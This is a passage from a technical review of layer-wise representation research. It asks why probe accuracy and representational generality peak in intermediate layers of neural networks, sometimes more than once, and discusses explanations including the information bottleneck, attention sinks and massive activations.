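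The idea of a middle peak comes largely from decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, for which the evidence here is thin. Batra and colleagues tested only four of them, all small, and only on multiple-choice questions. The median best layer was at a relative depth of 0.54, consistent with a middle peak. But in 77% of these runs, some layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best, so the curves were nearly flat. Half of the runs also used the readout designed for a summary token at the start of the text. If that means the first token, it can't contain information about the rest of the question, because each token in a decoder receives information only from earlier tokens.

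The study therefore doesn't refute the hump in large decoder-only models, but it does show that the middle layers aren't the best in every kind of language model. The last layer often isn't the best either, as it came first in only 23.5% of 383 encoder runs.

### Why a harder reading does not mean lost information

General information may still be present in the late layers when probe accuracy falls, but in a form that is harder to read. Cheng and colleagues found that probes became worse at telling which words a sentence contained, then improved again after the high-dimensional phase. Later layers receive no new text, so the information must have been present somewhere in the activations throughout. The researchers probed only the last token, and attention can copy information between tokens, so it may have been in other tokens.

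Information can also remain in the same vector in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose two properties of a text, *a* and *b*, are each either 1 or −1, and a layer stores them as two separate numbers. A linear probe can read either one perfectly. If the next layer stores *a* and the product *a* × *b* instead, no information is lost, because multiplying the two stored numbers gives *b*. But no linear probe can read *b* from them, since *b* is 1 when the two numbers have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. A probe with a hidden layer could recover it.

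New information may also outweigh the old. Lad and colleagues found that the outputs of one main component of each layer grow larger towards the end of the network. Two texts might have the same meaning but different next words. If the part of each vector that represents meaning has length 1, the part that represents the next word has length 5, and the two next-word parts are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the texts is 1/26, or about 0.04. The texts would look unrelated, although a trained probe could easily ignore the next-word part and recover the meaning.

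This may help reconcile two of the main results. Skean and colleagues used a benchmark in which 22 of the 32 tasks compare embeddings directly, without a trained classifier, so large next-word components would lower the late layers' scores. Cheng and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity with trained linear classifiers, and accuracy stayed high to the end. Running both kinds of test on the same layers of the same models, with the same readout, would show how much of the late decline is a real loss of general information.

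## 2021 to 2026: networks with more than one peak

Several studies since 2021 have reported more than one peak across a network's layers. Some tested a large set of tasks and counted how many each layer was best for, some measured the shape of the activations, and some tracked performance on the same task from layer to layer. The first two measures can have several peaks even if performance on every task has only one, so the strongest evidence for alternation comes from tasks on which performance falls and then rises again in later layers.

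### Two clusters of best layers for retinal images

In *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) used 140,000 photographs of the retina to predict 93 variables, including age, height, blood pressure and whether the photograph showed a left or a right eye. They trained one Inception v3 network per variable, each pretrained on ImageNet. They then fitted a linear regression for every variable at 19 layers of every network, about 164,000 regressions in total (93 × 93 × 19).

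Most of the individual curves had one peak. When a regression predicted a variable other than the one its network had learned, performance rose until the middle layers and then declined. When it predicted the learned variable, performance levelled off or kept rising towards the output.

The two peaks appeared when Blumer and colleagues counted how often each layer worked best across all pairs of different variables. The best layers clustered around layers 6 and 7 and around layers 11 and 12. The researchers wrote that they didn't know why. The clusters did not obviously match changes in the number of activations per layer, and the researchers suggested that correlations between the variables might be responsible.

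That suggestion is plausible. The count covers 8,556 pairs, but the shape of a curve depended more on the variable being predicted than on the one the network had learned. So one variable that is easiest to read at layer 6 could contribute as many as 92 entries near that layer. Two groups of related variables, each with a single peak, could produce both clusters. The count is therefore weak evidence that performance on any one variable fell and then recovered.

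In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered language models that accept images by adding a vector for a visual concept at one layer at a time. For each test sample, they recorded the layer where steering brought the model's text closest to the concept. In two sizes of Gemma 3, the best layers for concrete objects such as cats formed two clusters, one in the middle and one near the output. Emotions had a single cluster in the intermediate layers, and abstract concepts such as justice worked best in late layers. The two clusters for objects may come from different samples, and the patterns varied considerably between model families. The experiment also measured causal effect, which can peak at different layers than generality does.

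### Three peaks in the dimension of Llama-2-70B

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in transformers for proteins, images and text. They tested two language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-70B, on sentences from film reviews. GPT-2 XL did not show the second peak they had found in image models, but the intrinsic dimension of Llama-2-70B had three peaks and two local minima across the layers.

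They also measured how well each layer of Llama-2-70B separated positive from negative reviews. For each sentence, they found the nearest neighbours at that layer and calculated the share with the same sentiment:

label overlap = average of (neighbours with the same label / neighbours examined)

The overlap was highest at a relative depth of 0.3, where the dimension reached its first minimum. The three peaks therefore don't mark three places where sentiment is easiest to read.

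Their results for the image generator Image GPT show more clearly that dimension and usefulness can peak at different layers. They measured label overlap with 300 ImageNet categories, where the overlap expected by chance is about 0.003.

| Image GPT model | Dimension at first peak | Second peak in dimension | Highest label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (76 million parameters) | about 25 | no | 0.15 |
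| Medium (455 million) | 28 | yes | 0.27 |
| Large (1.4 billion) | 32 | yes | 0.35 |

In all three models, the overlap peaked at a relative depth of about 0.4. In the two larger models, the dimension dips between its two peaks at this depth. Valeriani and colleagues compare the largest model to an autoencoder, whose first half compresses an image into an abstract summary and whose second half reconstructs the image from it. On this reading, the two peaks in dimension lie on either side of a single peak in generality.

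The dimension also rose twice in the protein models. It peaked in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the output. The label overlap for distantly related proteins was about 0.8 throughout the low-dimensional layers and 0.4 in the last hidden layer, so usefulness again rose and fell once.

The extra peaks in dimension are probably real. Averaging the activations lowered the dimension in an image classifier but kept the shape of its curve. Measuring the large Image GPT's activations after its attention steps instead of after a normalisation step gave a similar curve. In language models, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) describes measurements on five separate sets of 10,000 Wikipedia extracts. Every model had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo,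 Pythia and Qwen had another in the late layers, similar to the second peak Cheng and colleagues had reported.

But the later part of the curve can depend on the prompt. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compares six models, including Llama-2-70B, on prompts with different numbers of worked examples. The number of examples had little effect on the dimension in the early layers, but the curves diverged from the middle layers onwards. In the last layers, the dimension was lower when the activations grouped more clearly by the letter of the answer. Some of the later structure that Valeriani and colleagues saw in Llama-2-70B may therefore be specific to the sentences they used.

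### Two peaks for relations and analogies

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) tracked the same tasks across layers and found two peaks. He gave models very short texts and trained probes to predict a property of each text from one layer's activations. The smaller of his two main models was Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers.

| What the probe had to predict | Example | Best layers of 28 |
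|---|---|---|
| A property of one object, such as whether it is edible | "An apple" | 2–7 |
| A relation between two things | "A church and organ" | 8–12 |
| Whether a four-object analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

The single-object test used 300 objects and 20 properties that people had listed for them. The relation tests covered how likely an object is to appear in a scene, whether two objects are related, and whether an animal would eat a food. For the food test, Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the other way round. Since a leaf suits a deer but not a lion, the probe couldn't succeed by learning which foods usually had a positive label.

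The hardest invalid analogies reversed the last two objects, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both halves still contain related objects, so a probe has to detect whether the relations match.

The results for the 28-layer model mostly fit the single-hump account, with more complex relations peaking in slightly deeper layers. However, the single-object curve rose again in the final layers, which Bogdan attributes to preparation for predicting the next word.

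He then repeated several of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. All three relation tests and the analogy test had two peaks, one at layers 12 to 16 and the other at layers 25 to 33, with a dip between them. These are relative depths of about 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.31 to 0.41. In the 28-layer model, relations peaked once, at about 0.29 to 0.43. The large model's second peak is therefore at about the same relative depth as the small model's only peak, and its early peak has no counterpart in the small model.

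The same tests found two peaks in Qwen2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek-V2.5 has 236 billion parameters, so size alone is not enough to produce the pattern. It differs from the other two models in several ways, including sending each token to only some of its subnetworks, so its result doesn't show which difference matters.

The double peak in Llama is probably not due to chance, because four tests dipped at about the same layers. But the individual tests are small. The test of whether two objects are related used 60 word pairs, and an accuracy of 80% on 60 independent cases has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The same author replicated the result in Qwen with the same kinds of text, so a mistake or quirk in the texts could affect both results.

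It is less certain that the dip is a loss of generality. The two peaks were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to the residual stream. A dip there doesn't mean the stream has lost the information, since what layer 14 added could still be present at layer 20. The evidence for alternation would be convincing only if the dip also appeared in the stream.

Another of Bogdan's experiments suggests that the layers in the dip may be retrieving information from earlier in the text. He added the same filler, about 100 words long, after each short text and read the activations at the filler's last word. The probes could still detect relations from the opening sentence, but in the 28-layer model they worked best in deeper layers than they had without the filler. In the 80-layer model, information about the opening sentence rose in the attention outputs at the same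 layers where information about relations dipped in the texts without filler. In the residual stream, information about the opening sentence was strongest around layer 35, close to the second peak.

Bogdan offers two explanations, which he calls speculative. The model may have one hierarchy for the current sentence and another for the wider context, or it may use the wider context to revise its initial representation of the sentence. In either case, the dip could reflect a change in where attention gets its information. The choice of token then matters a great deal, because the curves for the last word of a short text and for a word 100 words later can peak at different layers of the same model.

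### Zig-zags between neighbouring layers

The most literal alternation in Bogdan's results is in the 80-layer model. Between about layers 40 and 70, the probe accuracy of the attention outputs repeatedly jumped at one layer and dropped at the next.

To measure this, he correlated the change in accuracy at each layer with the change at the next. The average correlation was −0.33, so a rise tended to precede a fall. The jumps also tended to occur at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31. The 28-layer model had a similar correlation between successive changes (−0.41), but its jumps were almost uncorrelated across experiments (0.06).

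The zig-zags in the large model, which Bogdan interprets as coordination between neighbouring layers, could also arise if each layer's accuracy varied independently. A layer with unusually high accuracy would usually have a rise before it and a fall after it. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the accuracies of three successive layers, each varying independently with variance *v*. The two changes, *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₃ − *x*₂, share *x*₂ with opposite signs, so their covariance is −*v*. Each change has a variance of 2*v*, so their correlation is −0.5.

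If layers strictly alternated, every second change would be a rise, and changes two layers apart would have a strong positive correlation. Bogdan found correlations close to zero for changes two, three and four layers apart, as expected from unrelated values. In the small model, the zig-zag may therefore be mostly noise. In the large model, the agreement between experiments suggests that some attention layers contribute more than others, but these differences may not necessarily alternate regularly.

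The zig-zags also concern what attention adds to the residual stream, so they don't show that the stream itself becomes more general at one layer and less general at the next.

### A valley for both wording and meaning

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence for a dip in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They examined whether each layer groups texts by meaning or by shared words in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after training to follow instructions, and in two embedding models.

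Each item in their main test has three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else.

| | Facts about people and places | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Justin Fleming was originally from | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes |
| Paraphrase | Justin Fleming was native to | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes |
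| Distractor | Andrew Durante is originally from | People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes |

A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, a layer would succeed a third of the time.

The second test measured how much of the wording a layer retains. The researchers used a probe to identify each input token from its activations. The probe could apply any linear transformation before comparing the result with the model's input vectors, so rotation alone would not have lowered its score. For the third test, the researchers used the layers as embeddings for six types of task from MTEB, a benchmark Skean and colleagues had also used. They also tested whether a probe could identify which sense of a word a sentence used.

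| Test | Pattern from input to output |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase or distractor, average of all tokens | often dips in the middle, then recovers |
| Paraphrase or distractor, last token | flat or slowly improving in the middle, better later |
| Identifying the input token | high at first, lowest around the middle, partly recovers, falls near the output |
| Classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity | rises, dips, then recovers near the output |
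| Identifying a word's sense | dips, then partly recovers |
| Clustering | mostly improves, with large jumps between layers |
| Reranking search results | nearly constant |

The dip occurs at relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.6. Performance on four types of task that depend on meaning also falls in this region and then recovers, as alternation requires. The single-hump account, in which middle layers replace wording with meaning, would explain a loss of wording there but not a drop on these tasks.

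Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a large dip in the paraphrase test. The researchers used 4,752 caption items and 5,000 items about facts, so the standard error of a success rate is at most about 0.7 percentage points for either set. The averaged-token curve for Gemma 3 also stayed almost the same when they changed the instruction before the text. The uncertainty is harder to judge for the MTEB tasks, because Rizwan and colleagues chose large test sets and broad coverage over repeating each measurement on different splits of the data.

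They also averaged the MTEB curves over the datasets in each category. Classification, for example, combines banking requests, toxic comments and requests to a digital assistant. The average could therefore dip even if no single dataset does. Averaging is a less likely explanation because four categories dip, but curves for individual datasets would be better evidence.

The choice of readout also seems to matter. Performance on the paraphrase test was mostly flat across the middle layers when the last token was used. Rizwan and colleagues also used the last token for the embedding models in the MTEB tests, where performance stayed level or improved slowly in the middle layers before rising sharply. A flat stretch between two rises doesn't count as alternation because performance never falls. The clearest dips come from averaging tokens in models not trained to produce embeddings.

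### Why other studies find a peak in the same place

Skean and colleagues found that the best layer for MTEB tasks was often near the middle, and they linked this to the low prompt entropy of the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues also found low entropy there, but performance was weak and the best scores usually came from the last few layers, so low entropy is not sufficient for good embeddings. One of their embedding models had a similar dip in performance although its entropy stayed roughly constant across the layers, which shows that the dip does not require low entropy.

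The studies may disagree partly because they compare layers differently. Suppose a model scores 60 at relative depth 0.35, 55 at 0.5, 62 at 0.85 and 54 at the output. Skean and colleagues would report that the best intermediate layer beats the last by 8 points, while Rizwan and colleagues would report a valley in the middle. This difference in method doesn't explain why the studies disagree about where the best layer usually is.

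In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) studied that question in newer models and agreed with Skean and colleagues. They trained classifiers for 24 tasks in 31 languages on activations from nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, averaged over tokens. They took the activations from eight places within each layer, including the residual stream at the layer's output and a normalisation step that rescales the stream just before the feed-forward part. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models.

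| Model | Stream at last layer | Stream at depth 0.6 | Normalised stream at depth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% |

For the normalised stream, the best relative depth was close to 0.5 in the Llama and Gemma models and about 0.7 in Qwen3. The Llama and Gemma optimum is in the centre of the valley that Rizwan and colleagues found in the same two families. Both studies averaged over tokens and included classification tasks.

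Where in the layer the activations are measured may explain some of this. In the ordinary stream, the layer at depth 0.6 beat the last layer by only about half a point on average across the nine models, and it did worse in the smallest Llama. That comparison can't show whether the stream has a dip. Normalisation adds no information about the text, so it probably helps by making existing information easier for the classifier to use. A dip in the ordinary stream could partly reflect information that is harder for the classifier to use.

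The two studies also averaged different tokens. Odonnat and colleagues excluded special tokens such as the marker at the start of a text, whereas the formula that Rizwan and colleagues give averages every token. In the middle layers of some decoders, the start marker's activations become much larger than those of ordinary words, so including the marker in the average could obscure differences between texts in those layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the word-sense test, which uses the activations of individual words, also dipped. Repeating the MTEB measurements without special tokens would be an easy way to test whether the marker contributes.

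Odonnat and colleagues also examined image models and found single peaks. When the new images differed a lot from a model's training data, accuracy rose until an intermediate layer and then declined. After they continued training the model on the new images, accuracy rose until the last layers.

### When is a second peak credible?

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe for one task at every layer of an 80-layer model and tests each probe on 400 texts. The invented results below have two peaks.

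| Relative depth | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 400 | 272 | 312 | 288 | 308 | 252 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 78% | 72% | 77% | 63% |
| Standard error, in points | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* texts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A second peak is credible only if both the 6-point fall into the dip and the 5-point rise out of it are clearly larger than the noise.

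If each accuracy came from a different set of texts, the standard error of the rise would be √(2.2² + 2.1²), or about 3 points. The rise would be only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But the probes saw the same texts, and texts that are hard at one layer tend to be hard at the next. Only the texts where exactly one of the two probes is right affect the comparison. If *b* texts favour one layer and *c* favour the other:

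standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose the layer at 0.60 is right and the layer at 0.45 is wrong on 40 texts, and the reverse happens on 20. The rise is still 5 points, but its standard error is now 1.9 points, so the rise is 2.6 standard errors. If the corresponding counts for the fall are 44 and 20, the fall is about 3 standard errors, and both changes now look convincing.

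The fall and rise are still less convincing than they seem, because the researcher looked at 80 layers and picked the three that make the best pair of peaks. Random variation will have helped to make the chosen peaks high and the chosen dip low. Testing the same three layers on new texts avoids this bias. Suppose 400 new texts give accuracies of 77%, 73% and 76%. The fall is now 4 points and the rise 3, each with a standard error of about 2, so the rise is no longer distinguishable from noise. With 1,600 new texts, the standard errors would shrink to about 1 point, and the same fall and rise would be 4 and 3 standard errors. Unless a dip is much deeper than this, confirming it takes many hundreds of texts, far more than the 60 word pairs or 50 analogies in Bogdan's tests.

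These standard errors reflect only the choice of texts. Training the same network again from a different random start may move or remove the dip. If three training runs gave rises of 3, 4 and −1 points, the average would be 2 with a standard error of 1.5, so the second peak might be due to chance in individual runs. Very large models are too expensive to train several times, but smaller models with a second peak could be retrained to check this.

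To show a dip in generality, a study should find that performance on several unrelated tasks falls and recovers at about the same layers, using the same token and the same place within the layer. A confirmed dip on one task isn't enough. Batra and colleagues found that changing the readout alone can move the best layer from one end of a network to the other, so it is important to repeat the test with a second readout. If the dip appears with averaged tokens but not with the last token, it reflects the averaging more than the layer.

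Two controls would help to interpret a dip that passes these tests. The first is an untrained network with the same design. If it has the dip too, the dip may come from the architecture. The second is a small non-linear probe, which would show whether the information is harder to recover or has only changed into a form that a linear probe can't decode. Co-adaptation, which caused the dip in the 2014 control, is not a concern here because fitting a linear probe doesn't involve retraining the network's later layers.

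The decisive replication of Bogdan's result would use the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, test hundreds of new relations, and specify in advance that the two peaks and the dip should appear at the layers he reported. For the valley that Rizwan and colleagues found, the decisive replication would use their tasks and models, plot a separate curve for each dataset, and exclude special tokens from the averages.

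Looped transformers, which run the same sequence of layers several times before producing an output, may serve as a positive control, a case where a good test should find alternation. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), every loop repeats the same stages of processing, and these resemble the stages across the full depth of an ordinary model. If the generality of features follows these stages, it should peak once per loop. A method that finds only one broad peak in a looped model may be too coarse to detect alternation in an ordinary one.

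## 2017 to 2026: explanations for the rise and fall of generality

Generality rises and falls at least once in most of the networks described so far, and may do so twice in a few. Some researchers attribute this to the training objective, or to how many more layers a network has than it needs. Others point to how transformers treat the first token of a text, or propose that large models process a phrase and its wider context in separate stages. These explanations predict different numbers of peaks.

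### Pressure from the training objective

Training rewards a network only for the label or next token that its last layer produces. Layers near the output therefore don't need to keep information that the output doesn't depend on, while early layers have to keep whatever later layers may need. If this explains the decline in generality, a property of the input should become easier to decode across the layers that build features from it, then harder to decode in the layers after them. An untrained network should not show this pattern.

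*Prune and distill* checked this in the image classifier VGG-16 by measuring, for 250 units in each layer, how much each unit's activation reveals about the image patch it responds to. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about the angle of the main edge peaked in the fifth. Both then fell below their level in an untrained network, so training had removed this information. However, the measure covers single units, and a whole layer may still hold information that its units don't hold separately.

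Experiments that change the training objective provide stronger evidence. When Meta's researchers gave Perception Encoder a new objective, most of its useful features moved to the output. But this account doesn't explain why a property would fade and then return. It implies that the network should keep a property throughout if the output requires it, and shouldn't restore it otherwise.

### The information bottleneck

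Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, put the idea in mathematical form. They describe each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label, which is the average number of bits that the layer's activations reveal about each. If X is the input, T the layer's activations and Y the label, an ideal layer minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

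where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with the cost of a bit about the input. This is the information bottleneck: the layer should keep what predicts the label and as little else as possible.

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so information about the input can't increase with depth:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

Here H(X) is the total information in the input. This means that the amount of information cannot alternate across layers, or even rise once and then fall. Any explanation of a peak in generality therefore has to account for why information becomes easier and then harder to read.

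Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 over up to seven layers, to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins and recorded which patterns fell into which bins. The layers gained information about the label in a short early phase of training, then spent most of the remaining time losing information about the input. They attributed this compression to the randomness of training, which updates the weights using a small sample of examples at a time, and believed it largely explained why the networks could handle new data.

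Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and showed that it depends on the function each neuron applies. The original networks used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, most inputs push a neuron's output close to one of these limits. Nearly all outputs then fall in the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to about one bit. Most practical networks instead used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU networks showed no compression phase. Tanh networks compressed by a comparable amount even when trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. Some networks also generalised well without compressing.

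The bins matter so much because most networks give every input in a dataset different activations. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates the problem with 512 data points in four equal classes. Telling 512 points apart takes 9 bits, and a layer that keeps them distinct holds all 9 bits, however close together the points are. If each class forms a cluster small enough to fit in one bin, the estimate is only 2 bits, the same as for the class label alone. Of the 20 studies Geiger reviewed, five found no compression and nine had mixed results. He concluded that the measured compression is often geometric, meaning that points move closer together or cluster, without necessarily losing information. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) similarly links compression to clustering in networks with built-in noise, where mutual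 information roughly reflects how many clusters remain distinguishable.

Clustering like that in neural collapse is enough to explain a decline in generality, because a probe trained on limited data can't easily separate points that nearly coincide. Saxe and colleagues also tested inputs that were only partly relevant to the task. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant parts while the network was learning the task, not in a separate compression phase, even though their total information about the input could grow. The dispute therefore undermined the claims about two phases of training and the role of randomness, but left the idea that training suppresses irrelevant details largely intact.

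### Spare layers

A network deeper than its task requires may finish the useful processing early, leaving the surplus layers to compress the result. If so, adding layers should lengthen the decline in generality without moving its start, and a harder task should move the start towards the output. Both predictions fit the tunnel effect in image classifiers, where added layers joined the "tunnel" of compressing layers and training on more categories weakened the effect.

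Spare layers alone can't cause generality to decline, though. A spare layer that passed on its input unchanged wouldn't reduce generality, so something else, such as the training objective, has to make the layer compress its input.

The evidence for language models is thinner. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Csordás, Manning and Potts, who argue that deeper language models underuse their extra layers. On that view, the later layers mostly refine the probabilities of next words. One might have expected few spare layers, because predictions of varied text can always be improved a little.

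*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one whose middle layers are narrower. In the ordinary model, the entropy of the token vectors (the logarithm of an effective rank) falls almost to zero in the middle layers, a pattern called a compression valley. The narrower model has no such valley, as one would expect if unused width caused it. But a single oversized vector can cause the same valley, and narrowing the layers may have kept such a vector from forming.

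### Attention sinks and massive activations

The input to a language model often begins with a start marker, a special token without content. In the middle layers, many attention heads direct much of their attention to this token, which makes it an attention sink. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. The start marker is a harmless target because these heads copy almost no information from it.

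The marker's vector also becomes extremely long because of massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes these as entries, typically fewer than ten, that are a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these huge values form. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward part of layer 2 adds them to the residual stream. They stay there until the feed-forward part of layer 31 cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

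The feed-forward part of layer 2 amplifies vectors that point in a particular direction. The size of the resulting massive activations grows roughly with the square of a vector's component in that direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way in every text, and its vector reliably points in that direction. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and in each model at least 98% of the items developed massive activations.

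These values also make it easy for attention heads to find the first token. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. If a vector has a few huge entries, rescaling shrinks its other entries to almost zero, so the vector looks nearly the same in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that attention sinks consistently appear in the layers after the massive activations begin.

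### Why one long vector forces a low effective rank

Put the vectors of a text's tokens in a table with one row per token. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total one can get by choosing a single direction and adding up the squares of all the rows' components along it. If we choose the start marker's own direction, the marker contributes its whole squared length, *M*. The other tokens have squared lengths that add up to *R*, and they contribute a fraction α of this, depending on how closely they line up with the marker. The best direction must do at least as well:

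σ₁² ≥ *M* + α*R*

The squared singular values add up to *M* + *R*. If *c* = *M*/*R*, the largest one therefore has a share of at least

(*c* + α) / (*c* + 1)

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this share approaches 1 as the marker grows, regardless of the other tokens, and use this result to derive an upper bound on the entropy.

For example, 100 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, have equal singular values, so their effective rank is 100. If one vector grows to a length of 50, its squared singular value becomes 2,500 while the other 99 stay at 1. The largest then makes up 2,500/2,599, or 96.2%, of their sum, and the effective rank falls to about 1.4. The fall is much smaller if we don't square the singular values.

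| Length of the longest vector | Effective rank, squared singular values | Effective rank, without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the marker's length typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so either version would come close to its minimum.

The other 99 vectors in this example are unchanged. They are still at right angles, and without the long vector their effective rank is 99. The next layer first rescales all the vectors to the same length, which brings the effective rank back to 100. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a layer has made its representation of the text more abstract or discarded details.

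A long vector can still distort a readout that averages over tokens. Suppose two unrelated texts begin with the same marker vector of length 50, and each has 99 other token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another and to the marker. Including the marker raises the cosine similarity of the two averages from 0 to 0.96, which would make the texts look almost identical.

But massive activations usually last from the early layers almost to the output. This effect alone therefore wouldn't explain why the valley Rizwan and colleagues found with averaged tokens lies at relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.6.

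### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that massive activations divide a language model into three phases.

| Phase | Relative depth | Where attention goes | Start marker compared with other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0 to 0.2 | many tokens | similar length |
| Compress | 0.2 to 0.85 | often the start marker | can be over 1,000 times longer |
| Refine | 0.85 to 1 | specific positions, such as the previous token | less than 10 times longer |

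Early layers combine information from across the text. The attention sinks then largely stop this mixing, and the researchers think this keeps the tokens from becoming too similar. In the last layers, the vectors return to comparable lengths and the model refines its prediction of the next word. The boundaries between these phases vary, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer.

The researchers tested this in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The marker became long, entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared at about the same layers. Changes in the marker's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks. Gemma 7B developed the same imbalance differently, as its marker was long from the start and its early layers shortened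 the other tokens.

To test for causation, the researchers removed the feed-forward part's contribution to the marker at the layers where the marker grows. In Llama 3 8B, removing it at the first layer alone kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, instead of letting it drop to 0.02. The share of heads that used the marker as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the marker grows in several stages, and compression disappeared only when the researchers removed the contribution at every stage. In some cases, sinks persisted after the compression had gone.

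These interventions show that massive activations cause low entropy in ordinary language models. They don't show that low entropy makes the middle layers more general, because the researchers measured entropy, attention sinks and vector lengths, not how useful each layer was for other tasks.

Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, found the same pattern in Evo, a model of DNA. Effective rank peaked at layers 9 and 10 and collapsed at layer 11, where a first-token sink also became stronger. This evidence is correlational.

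The theory also predicts that embedding tasks work best in the compressed phase, while generating text requires all the layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested both predictions on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes were most accurate at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75 and became less accurate after that. When they read the answers from the same layers through the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until a depth of 0.4 to 0.6 and then rose sharply. They also repeated Skean and colleagues' 32 embedding tasks on larger models and again found the best layers between 0.25 and 0.75.

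These results fit the theory but only weakly support it. The compressed phase covers 65% of the network, so a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two-thirds of the time. The logit lens measures progress on the training task, so its results should improve towards the output anyway. Pressure from the training objective should therefore produce the same contrast between embedding and generation even if massive activations play no role.

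### Models trained without massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained language models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one or a few design choices at a time. They measured how well the models predicted text by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next.

| Change to the ordinary model | Largest activation | Attention sinks | Perplexity |
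|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function in place of rescaling | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gates that let the model turn down attention outputs | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Sinks remained common even when the massive activations almost disappeared. In the last row, the activations became ten times larger while sinks became much rarer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also cites an experiment in which changing the attention mechanism suppressed massive activations but not sinks. The two phenomena therefore don't have to occur together, although they share a cause in ordinary models.

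The results also challenge the idea that processing requires compression by massive activations, since models with much smaller activations predicted text equally well. Sun and colleagues did not compare how useful the layers were for other tasks, so their experiments do not show whether the middle layers would still be the most general.

### Two hierarchies or a revised first reading

Bogdan suggests two explanations for the double peak in Llama 3.3 70B, and both would allow information to fade and return. If large models have two hierarchies, the local one goes from grammar to the meaning of a phrase or sentence, then passes its results to a second that represents the wider document. The relation between a church and an organ could then be easy to read at the end of the local hierarchy and again when the document-wide hierarchy uses it.

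Alternatively, the model may form an initial representation of the phrase at the early peak, use attention to gather information from the wider context during the dip, and produce an updated representation at the later peak.

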